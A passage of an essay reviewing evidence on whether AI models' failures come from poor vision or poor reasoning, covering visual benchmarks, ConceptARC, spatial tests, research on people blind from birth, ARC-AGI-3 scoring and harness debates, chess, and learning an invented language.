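People who leave images out of a test assume that a model can see poorly and still reason well. If that is true, a test in words measures its reasoning fairly. But a model may make mistakes about a floor plan because it understands space poorly. In that case it will make similar mistakes when someone describes the floor plan in words, and poor vision won't explain them.

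Evidence on this question comes from tests of models on similar problems with and without pictures, and from decades of psychological research on people blind from birth.

### How much of the trouble is visual?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 prompts meant to be so easy that a frontier model's failure would seem absurd. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter in each word on a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Most of the team were from Google DeepMind.

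The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The team cared more about consistency, so it compared two measures. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, then over *k* attempts

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k answers are right. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.99% but a pass^4 of 66%. The exam's main measure, family pass^4, requires consistency across the variants in a family and across repeated runs. The team calls the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. The top five models reached 100% on family pass@4 and averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

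That drop sounds worse than it is because rare errors add up when every answer must be right. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with it than with text and symbols. The exact share depends on how many picture questions the exam contains and how the team chose them, since they used only seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong in four tries. Still, the small benefit from extra reasoning time is consistent with models misreading the images, because thinking for longer about a misread image won't correct it.

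The remaining errors came from the rest of the exam. Some of its text questions ask a model to manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore what they mean. Others set a prohibition or a format that goes against how the model usually writes, and a few involve simple sums or everyday cause and effect. People make some of these mistakes too, for example in the party game where nobody may say "yes" or "no".

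The models do much worse on purely visual tests. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) draws on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. In its pilot study, even the best model was about 20% behind six-year-olds. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test made up of tasks that nobody can do at a glance, such as following one rope through a tangle. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about things that a scene implies but doesn't show. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses everyday questions, such as how many eggs three trays can hold.

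| Test | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision (January 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.7% | 94.1% |
| ActiveVision (July 2026) | GPT-5.5, 10.6% | 96.1% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense (October 2026) | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | 93.1% |
| HumanSightBench (November 2026) | GPT-6 Astra, 65.6% within three tries | Three checkers had to get every question right |

The gap on HumanSightBench is partly a result of how the questions were selected. Su and colleagues dropped questions that models had already mastered and kept only those that all three human checkers had answered correctly, so the score doesn't measure how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph. The weakness is also uneven. Astra solved 83.4% of the questions about fine visual differences but only 27.5% of those about counting, and no other model did better at counting.

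### Looking again

ActiveVision shows most clearly what goes wrong. Its images are meant to contain more than a short description can convey. Twenty dots scattered at random, for example, have 190 pairwise relations, too many to put into a sentence. A person handles such an image by looking at one part, forming a guess and looking again.

With extra reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 2.4% of the 85 questions, the same share as it solved without the pictures. At maximum reasoning effort, it solved 10.6%, at almost a hundred times the cost per question. On three tasks that involve following a path, the models usually went wrong within the first step or two and never completed a path correctly in 18 runs. In crowded scenes they counted too few objects, and they missed a larger share as the number of objects grew.

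The team then let some models write and run their own image-processing code. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, although it took about 14 minutes per question, compared with half a minute for people. Many of the remaining errors were like one in a maze, where an agent's code mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor. The agent accepted the resulting route even though the mistake was easy to see in its own marked-up picture.

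Neither the age of these models, which are all older than GPT-6 Astra, nor the small comparison group of three people can fully explain a gap of 85 points. The results suggest that poor vision handicaps the models and that more thought doesn't remove the handicap.

The skill that Zhang and colleagues describe involves attention, memory and judgment. Someone who traces a rope has to remember where she is, decide where to look next and notice when a guess has gone wrong. A model could be bad at these steps for reasons that have little to do with poor vision.

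### Where does seeing stop?

Guo and colleagues tried to separate failures of sight from failures of thought by sorting mistakes. One of their questions shows two parked cars and asks whether another vehicle would fit between them. Another shows somebody running after a bus and asks why they stopped. The team removed any question that a close-up of the picture would settle, so all the remaining questions require some inference. Twenty people answered 93.1% of them correctly. Astra answered 53.6% correctly with the pictures and 6.6% without them, so it was using the pictures.

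The researchers sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, meaning errors about things visible in the picture, and 41% to "latent inference", meaning errors about things the picture only implies. Only 5% came from faulty logic, a figure that defenders of the near-human view could cite as strong support.

The division between the other two causes is less solid because it depends on how two kinds of mistake are classified. The most common mistake, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual clue. The researchers counted it as a failure of inference, but it could just as well be a failure of sight, which would raise perception's share to 74%. The next most common, at 20%, was misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role. They counted this as a failure of perception, but telling a guest from a waiter takes some knowledge of restaurants. Counting these errors as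 failures of understanding instead would lower perception's share to 33%.

Other results from the test are mixed. When four combinations of model and software could crop, enlarge and re-examine the images, they made 759 mistakes in total, down from 944, so many of the original errors must have come from not looking carefully enough. But mistakes about depth, such as assuming that two objects that overlap in a photograph are lined up in space, only fell from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture doesn't reveal depth, and people fill in what's missing using what they know about how things are arranged in the world.

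Models also did worst on questions about people's intentions and social roles, averaging 24.4% on these and 34.1% on the rest. Poor visual perception might explain some of the difference, because a cue like a raised eyebrow is a small detail, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

### The same puzzle in digits and in pictures

Presenting the same problem in different forms is a better method than sorting errors. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside, or same and different. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The text version replaces each colour with a digit from 0 to 9.

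| Solver | Digits | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% |

The table gives the scores of 2025 models without programming tools. The scores appear to support a clean split between failures of sight and failures of thought, since the puzzles are the same and the models fail only on the picture versions.

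In the study, each solver also had to state the rule it had used. In the picture version, with programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models had therefore understood some puzzles that they got wrong, and poor sight hid their sound reasoning. For example, they often misjudged the size of the grid, so they drew it incorrectly despite having the right idea.

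In the text version, by contrast, the scores overstated how well the models understood the puzzles. About 27% of o3's correct answers relied on a rule that was wrong or didn't capture the puzzle's intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended answer is the colour in the middle of the row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits, sort them by size and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. But the digits only stand for colours, and someone looking at the coloured row would have no reason to put red (2) before green (3).

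The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because they saw pictures, with no digits to distract them, and about 19% of their rules for correct answers were missing or too vague to classify. People might well take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits. The finding still matters for designing tests without images, because turning a picture into symbols can add clues as well as remove obstacles. The same caution applies to the text grids of ARC-AGI-3.

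A simple remedy is to reassign the digits at random for each puzzle and see whether the score holds up. This change usually breaks a rule about numerical order but doesn't affect a rule about the middle of the row. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues on ARC-AGI-1 and its successor suggested that models relied too heavily on the usual numbering.

### When the pictures go and the trouble stays

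ConceptARC shows failures that disappear, or mostly disappear, once the picture does. Finding one's way around a building is a different matter.

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) introduced SPACE, a benchmark that includes ten virtual building layouts. Each model was led through a building, then asked to give directions and distances between landmarks, choose the correct map, retrace its route and find a shortcut. The tests presented the buildings in three ways: a walker's view, overhead pictures and small overhead maps made of letters. GPT-4o did only slightly better with the letter maps, averaging 32.6%, than with the overhead pictures, where it averaged 28.8%. It averaged 23.0% with the walker's view, and guessing would have scored 15%.

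People found the letter maps harder too. They chose the right map every time from overhead pictures but only 66.7% of the time from letters. They still scored well above GPT-4o on tasks such as directions, where people got 66.7% in the letter version and GPT-4o got 28.7%, with four answers to choose from.

Text helped a good deal on the paper-and-pencil psychology tests in the same study. GPT-4o averaged 65.2% with text and 40.1% with images. With text, it found target characters in a crowded grid as well as people do. Part of the improvement came from easier questions, because the text version of a test of mentally rotating solid objects used only flat shapes. Performance on mazes was poor in both versions.

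These results are the main evidence against separating failures of sight from failures of thought. If models failed only because they see poorly, they should have been able to navigate the letter maps. But GPT-4o is an old model, and later work shows more precisely what is missing.

*SpatialText* (2026) tested models on spaces described only in words. They were good at finding facts stated in the text and at reasoning with fixed directions such as north and south, but they failed badly when they had to take the viewpoint of somebody inside the scene. Suppose you walk into a kitchen with the sink on your left, cross to the far wall and turn round. The sink is now on your right, which most people know at once because they can imagine themselves turning. Some of the models' errors seemed to come from common associations between words, as if they had treated every room as the same kind of room.

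*World2Mind* (2026) presents a tool that turns a scene into a structured text description. Without images or this description, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did little better than guessing on spatial questions. With the description but still no images, they judged object sizes and planned routes almost as well as they did with full vision. So these models had difficulty building a map of a scene, but could reason about its layout once the tool had organised it for them.

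*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) also notes that in two earlier studies of simple grid worlds, performance varied widely with the format of the layout and the phrasing of the question, and its own findings agree. A single low score on letter maps may therefore reflect the format rather than the model's reasoning. Repeated failure across several ways of describing the same room would be much stronger evidence of a reasoning problem.

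Poor vision can't explain models' failures at spatial reasoning in words, though this evidence doesn't rule out that they could improve at it. The next question is how people who have been blind from birth handle this kind of reasoning.

### What people blind from birth can do

People born blind reason well, and this is the best evidence that reasoning doesn't depend on sight. Mental pictures sometimes even get in the way. Knauff and May (2006), in *Mental Imagery, Reasoning, and Blindness*, gave people short logical problems, such as working out from two statements which of three animals is the cleanest. Sighted people did worse when the comparison called up a vivid image, as comparing cleanliness does. People totally blind from birth showed no such effect.

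Spatial reasoning also survives early blindness. In *Mental Rotation by the Blind* (Marmor and Zaback, 1976), people felt two shapes and decided whether they were the same or mirror images. Both blindfolded sighted people and people blind from an early age took longer the further one shape was turned from the other, so both groups were evidently rotating the shapes in their minds. The early-blind group was slower and made more mistakes, which suggests that vision makes mental rotation easier but isn't required for it.

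Knowledge of how things look is the harder case, since it seems to be what a blind person must lack. In *Language and Experience*, Landau and Gleitman (1985) studied a blind child called Kelli, who used the word "look" from an early age. When told to look up, blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back, but Kelli raised her hands. She used the word sensibly, to mean exploring with her hands, and distinguished this from merely touching.

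Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, asked adults blind from birth to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Their answers largely matched those of sighted people on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they had simply memorised descriptions. Their errors suggested that they inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, a bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird.

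A later study by Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but understood just as well why things have the colours they do. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars. Their predictions about invented objects, and their explanations, were also similar.

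These findings support the near-human view in one respect. Speech and text can evidently convey a great deal about the structure of a world the listener has never seen, so a mind without vision needn't have a shallow understanding of it. The findings also suggest that questions about colour would test a language model better if they used invented objects instead of familiar ones such as bananas.

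The analogy is limited because a model trained only on text has no first-hand experience from any sense, while a person who has never seen still walks through rooms, handles tools, hears where a voice is coming from and learns language from people who respond to her. The evidence from blind people therefore shows that thought is possible without sight, but it can't show that thought is possible without any senses at all.

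### Words for things you do with your hands

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to concepts when the senses are missing, in *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They had language models rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated. Some ratings were about feeling or abstraction, such as how pleasant a word is. Others were about the senses, such as how far we know a thing by its smell, or about movement, such as how much it involves the hands or feet.

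The models' ratings agreed most with people's on qualities unrelated to the body, less on the senses, and least on movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on ratings related to sight.

That last result links the gap to a particular kind of missing experience, which fits the near-human view's claim that missing data causes many of the models' oddities. But it also shows that missing experience affects what the model takes ordinary words to mean as well as how it handles images, so a tester can't remove its effects just by leaving out pictures.

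The practical importance of this difference is less clear. Ratings show how a concept is organised, but only testing on tasks can show whether the difference does any harm. A person with no sense of smell, for example, might rate "rose" strangely and still run a good flower shop. The models in the study are also several generations old.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Some philosophers and scientists would say that all of this misses the real problem, because minds develop through acting in the world. On this view, an infant learns what "behind" means by crawling around a chair, and a creature that had never moved could only copy how others use the word. One strong version, which Zhang and colleagues call the sensorimotor account, holds that seeing is simply having mastered how the view changes as one moves.

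A famous experiment with kittens gives this view some support. Held and Hein (1963), in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, kept kittens in the dark except for sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked, pulling a second round in a basket, so both had much the same view. Afterwards only the walkers could judge distances and avoid a drop, so seeing alone had not been enough. The passengers soon recovered once they could move about freely, which also suggests that their problems came from a lack of active movement.

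Some results on models look similar. Models do worst on tasks where people draw on their experience of moving, such as tracing a path, judging depth or imagining a turn. The SPACE researchers point out that psychologists have linked the development of spatial ability to having a body, while frontier models learn from text, images and video without acting on anything.

Understanding an action does not always require the bodily experience of performing it. In *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation Without Motor Simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested people born without arms or with very short ones. Across eight experiments, they recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm movements about as well as anyone else, though they could never have made those movements themselves.

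Those who think intelligence requires a body can reply that these people had legs, eyes and a lifetime of doing things by other means. They are right, and no human case can refute them, because nobody has grown up without a body. Only AI models could provide a counterexample. Models have now produced original proofs in mathematics and mastered many unfamiliar games, so the view has become hard to maintain, unless its defenders define intelligence so that no such achievement could count. Models' knowledge is still indirectly connected to bodies, since nearly everything they have read came from people who had them.

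The weaker claim is more plausible. Having a body probably makes some kinds of thinking much easier to learn, especially thinking about space from a moving point of view. Written descriptions may teach that ability poorly, because people rarely write down facts as obvious as that a sink on their left will be on their right when they turn round.

A careful tester would therefore keep the kitchen problem separate, along with tasks about the feel of a wet rope, even though it contains no pictures. Failing it would still count as a failure, but how much that should change one's view is another question. The card game taught over the telephone avoids most of this difficulty, because someone who had never held a playing card could learn it from the rules.

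## Can models learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people?

The card game taught over the telephone tests whether a learner can use rules that somebody has explained. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test because it leaves out the explanation. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a few controls, and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. In March 2026 every frontier model tested scored below 1%. By November the best had reached 100%, although the score depends heavily on how much the harness lets a model remember.

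### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

The idea behind the games comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the foundation. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because even a system that learns very slowly can become skilled with enough practice or data. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates his definition, under which a generally intelligent system acquires new skills efficiently and solves problems it was not designed or trained to solve.

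Chollet's view conflicts with the *Nature* comment, which treats a chess master who needed ten years as the equal of one who needed one year. He would agree that they play equally well, but he would call the faster learner more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge.

That condition is hard to meet, since a pianist will learn the organ faster than an equally intelligent beginner. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are therefore meant to need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children usually have before the age of four. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that things can be inside or outside other things, that objects fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys, and they don't use green to mean "go".

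Efficiency could mean using little time, computation or data, or taking few risks. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reduces all of these to the number of moves a player makes when first playing a game. Thinking doesn't count, so a player who thinks for an hour before each move gets the same score as one who makes the same moves immediately. The count also excludes everything a player learned before the game, including what a model learned from its training data.

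### What the games are like

The board is a 64-by-64 grid, and each cell takes one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to teach the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

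In the game cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a small pattern in the top left corner. Nobody tells the player that the pattern is a target or that the object is a bucket. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest explain only how to reply.

The designers also checked that players couldn't win by luck or by reusing a solution from another game. They aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they accepted some luck on the first level. To compare two games, they looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, they judged the games too similar.

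### Scoring a level by hand

For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the model took. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score as the square of *h/a*, with a maximum of 1.15:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

(The formula printed in the technical report squares the maximum as well, but the report's own text also puts the limit at 115%.)

Suppose four people finish a level in 14, 18, 20 and 31 actions. The baseline is the middle value. With an even number of people, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle values, which here is 20. A model that finishes in 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64%. One that needs 40 actions scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. A model that finishes in 16 actions would score 156%, but the limit reduces this to 115%.

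Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. If this is the fourth level, the model's 64% contributes 0.64 × 4/21, or about 12 points out of 100, to its score for the game. That score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a player who completes only the first five levels can get at most 15/21, or 71%, however well they play. The final score is the average over all the games.

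Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. A model that cleared only the first level of every six-level game, in as many actions as the human baseline, would score 4.8%. If it took three times as many actions, it would score 0.5%. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of one game in nine, and cleared nothing else, would also score 0.5%.

### How well did people do?

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants received at least $115, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could try each game only once, usually for no more than 20 minutes, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the people who tried it, usually about ten, finished every level.

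The statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished another. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

The baseline is also harder to match than "the human median" suggests, because each level's median excludes people who gave up on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Although this estimate comes from a competitor, it fits the completion figures much better than Alberto's claim, in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that people reliably score above 90%.

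The figures of 100% for people and under 1% for models measure different things. The human figure was the share of games that at least two people could finish, while the models' figure was an efficiency score. On the models' scale, the comparable human figure was probably closer to 50% than to 100%. A forum critic, momom2, called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. That accusation goes too far, since ARC Prize published both its rules and the replays.

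### From below 1% to 100%

The Decoder reported in March that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. At that time, models were compared with the second-best of ten people. ARC Prize soon switched to the median, because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. Even after the change, the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%, so the harsh baseline had not been the main reason for the low scores.

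ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 replays from the spring by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan for copying the target. Models also kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves trying those games' controls.

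A model could win a level without understanding it. In a game called ka59, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept applying the same theory and never recovered. People found this game hard too, and three of the ten who tried it didn't finish even the first level.

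GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. According to Alberto, it was the first frontier model to finish a game in ARC Prize's verified tests. It usually worked out what the objects and controls did, but failed when it had to turn that knowledge into a long plan. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

In September, GPT-6 Astra more than doubled that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one carries forward the model's visible replies between moves, and the other also preserves its private reasoning. With private reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

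The table shows scores on games that ARC Prize keeps private. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard-harness scores for the last three models. The other scores come from ARC Prize, whose *Results* page doesn't specify the harness for Fable 5.2's higher score.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
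| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not specified) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Gemini 4 Carbon also reached 99.1% in November, again with no harness specified.

ARC Prize now reports that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, a pattern it describes as nearly all-or-nothing. Astra's results disproved ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that even a model able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person.

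Smaller and cheaper models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November. Yet Inkling scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of coloured-grid puzzles. A high score on these static puzzles, whose format has been public for years, is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model explores an unfamiliar game.

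Astra was efficient in moves but expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet's definition would allow a tester to count that cost, but the score doesn't include it.

Astra also did not play the way a person would. It kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. People without paper would be unlikely to track a game like that. The results support the claim that the best models learn quickly, but they provide little evidence that the models think like us.

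### What happens when a model forgets its own thoughts

OpenAI investigated the standard harness after Sol's poor result in July. Before each move, Sol reasoned privately about what the objects were and what to try next. The harness then discarded this reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes, so Sol had to interpret the game again on every turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 boards. A model fifty moves into a game might no longer have had access to the opening moves, where it had learned the controls.

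When OpenAI kept Sol's private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated only a sixth as much text. The new score was about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, a far smaller gap than Sol's official score of 7.8% suggested at the time.

On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with private reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with it set to low. This is likely because a model without private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. When private reasoning was preserved too, the effort setting hardly mattered, and Astra scored 96.7% even with private reasoning off.

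### Which harness allows a fair comparison with a person?

ARC Prize defends its standard harness by saying that it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also argues that the harness provides all the information needed to solve a game and lets the model keep any notes, so a truly general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a related criticism of the publicity for Astra. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

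Results from elaborate harnesses also deserve distrust. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness's builders had supplied some of the intelligence behind the higher score, and it didn't carry over.

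Preserving a model's reasoning is a different kind of help, because it adds no strategy. OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products, and they are as useful for writing code as for playing games. The people tested in San Francisco also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. Testing them under the standard harness's conditions would mean erasing their memory after every move and giving them their last few notes, which would not be a good measure of how fast people learn.

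The standard harness is reasonable for comparing models with each other, though it may favor some of them. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. The harness that preserves reasoning is better for comparing a model with a person.

The comparison probably favours the model slightly, because the testers had no scratch pad, while a model can reread long stretches of its own record word for word. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, where it built maze solvers and tools for predicting guards' movements. These tools are impressive, but a fair comparison would also give the testers a computer.

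These results fit the narrower near-human view, which holds that weak memory makes models seem less capable than they are. Restoring a model's memory of its own reasoning removed most of the gap for Sol and nearly all of it for Astra. However, memory can't explain everything, because scores on the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% within the year.

### Do the games avoid images and recorded data?

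The games don't qualify as non-visual tasks, even though a model receives each board as text, with a symbol for the colour of every cell. People see the board on a screen, and the games are about space. They involve turning, mirroring, pushing, and finding a way through mazes, which nobody could do comfortably from a spoken description alone.

Models now succeed at these games, so there is no longer a failure to blame on trouble seeing the board. ARC Prize doubted that explanation even when models were failing, because the right harness let the same model win some of the games from the same text. The text format may even help models, since exact coordinates are useful for planning a route, and ConceptARC showed that symbols can offer shortcuts that a picture doesn't.

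The second condition is more troublesome. The official scores come from private games, which the designers made harder than the public ones and different from them. A model can't have memorised the solutions to the private games unless they leaked, and ARC Prize considers that risk small. But the format has been public since July 2025, when ARC Prize released three games for a preview contest. It has since published 25 games in all, with step-by-step recordings of people playing them, so developers could have trained their models on imitations of them.

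Something like this seems to have happened with the earlier puzzles. Chollet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. The model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the colour code the puzzles use. The researchers concluded that the training data must have contained a good deal of ARC material, though they couldn't tell whether anyone had included it deliberately or how much it helped.

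Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose entries run offline on limited hardware, with a score of 72.56%. The winning system was built specially for the contest and isn't generally intelligent, so a score that high on new games of this type doesn't by itself prove general intelligence.

How much Astra's result counts depends on whether OpenAI trained it on imitations of these games. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was still tied to how well the training data covered a subject. If nobody prepared Astra for games like these, its result is strong evidence against that view. If OpenAI did train it on imitations, the result shows only that a model can learn a new game of a type it has practised. Even that is more than recall, because each private game has its own hidden rules and the model had to discover them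 in fewer moves than most people need. ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI and points out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It plans a successor benchmark for early 2027 that will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

### A game that came out too late to study

Commercial games offer another check because their release dates can be compared with a model's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's cutoff. Players build a deck of cards and use it to fight monsters. Most of the important information is printed on the cards as words and numbers, so the game is closer than ARC-AGI-3 to one that people could play by telephone.

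The game came out too late for Sol's training data to have included guides to the finished version, but the data could have included guides to the first Slay the Spire, which has been popular for years and works in much the same way. A person who had played the first game would start with the same advantage. The larger weakness is that this was a single success, with no count of failed attempts and no human beginners for comparison. It shows that Sol could adapt to a sequel, but not how quickly.

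### Chess

Chess has one of the longest written records of any game, with centuries of books and databases of millions of games. Its standard notation records each move in a few characters, so a model can follow a game without images. If missing data were the main cause of models' odd failures, they should play chess well.

Some models still played chess very badly in July. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post by jonathan (2026), draws on ChessBench, a site that tests language models at chess. The site's best model that month, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an Elo rating of 1149, about the level of a casual player. Grandmasters usually have ratings of 2500 or more, and a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker one. The best model also lost up to 8.5% of its games by making an illegal move, and weaker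 models lost up to about a third of their games that way.

In one comparison, a version of Claude Opus chose a legal move 8% of the time, and 73% of the time when the software listed all the legal moves. Much of its difficulty was evidently in working out what each piece could do, which anyone who has learned the rules can do by looking at the board. People also make illegal moves, most often by overlooking a check, but a player who made them as often as Opus did would not be said to know the game.

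These figures come from a summary that the blogger had Claude write, and they describe models older than GPT-6 Astra, so they don't establish how well the current leading models play. They do show that a model can lose track of the board even in a game with a vast record, so a lack of data can't explain the failure. Astra tracked pieces by coordinates through hundreds of frames in games it had never seen. Testing it on chess games from unusual starting positions, with no list of legal moves, would show whether it can also track a chessboard when memorised openings don't help.

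## Can models learn new languages, codes and rules from text alone?

A model that receives chess moves as text still has to keep track of a board. Languages, codes and written rules don't involve a board or a picture, so tests built on them come closest to the card game taught by telephone. In the best of these tests, a leading model now matches very talented people. Only models have taken several of the other tests, which makes those scores much harder to interpret.

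Some tests give a model the rules and check whether it can apply them, while others give it only examples from which it must work out the rules.

### A language in four sentences

Suppose a tester invents a language and gives a learner these translations.

| Sentence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| miku sefa dora | The dog sees the bird |
| mikun sefa dora | The dogs see the bird |
| miku sefan doran | The dog sees the birds |
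| sefan miku lopi | The birds follow the dog |

The learner must now translate "The dogs follow the bird" and "The birds follow the dogs".

The top two sentences differ only in the number of dogs, and only one word changes between them. So "miku" means dog, and adding -n makes it plural. "Sefa" gains the same ending when there are several birds, so it means bird, which leaves "dora" to mean see. The verb comes last, after the subject and then the object.

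The verb's ending is less obvious. It gains an -n when several birds are seen, but not when several dogs do the seeing. The verb therefore changes with whoever is acted on, rather than with whoever acts, as in English. The last sentence fits, since several birds follow one dog and "lopi" has no -n. The answers are "mikun sefa lopi" and "sefan mikun lopin". A learner who follows English habits would wrongly write "mikun sefa lopin" for the first.

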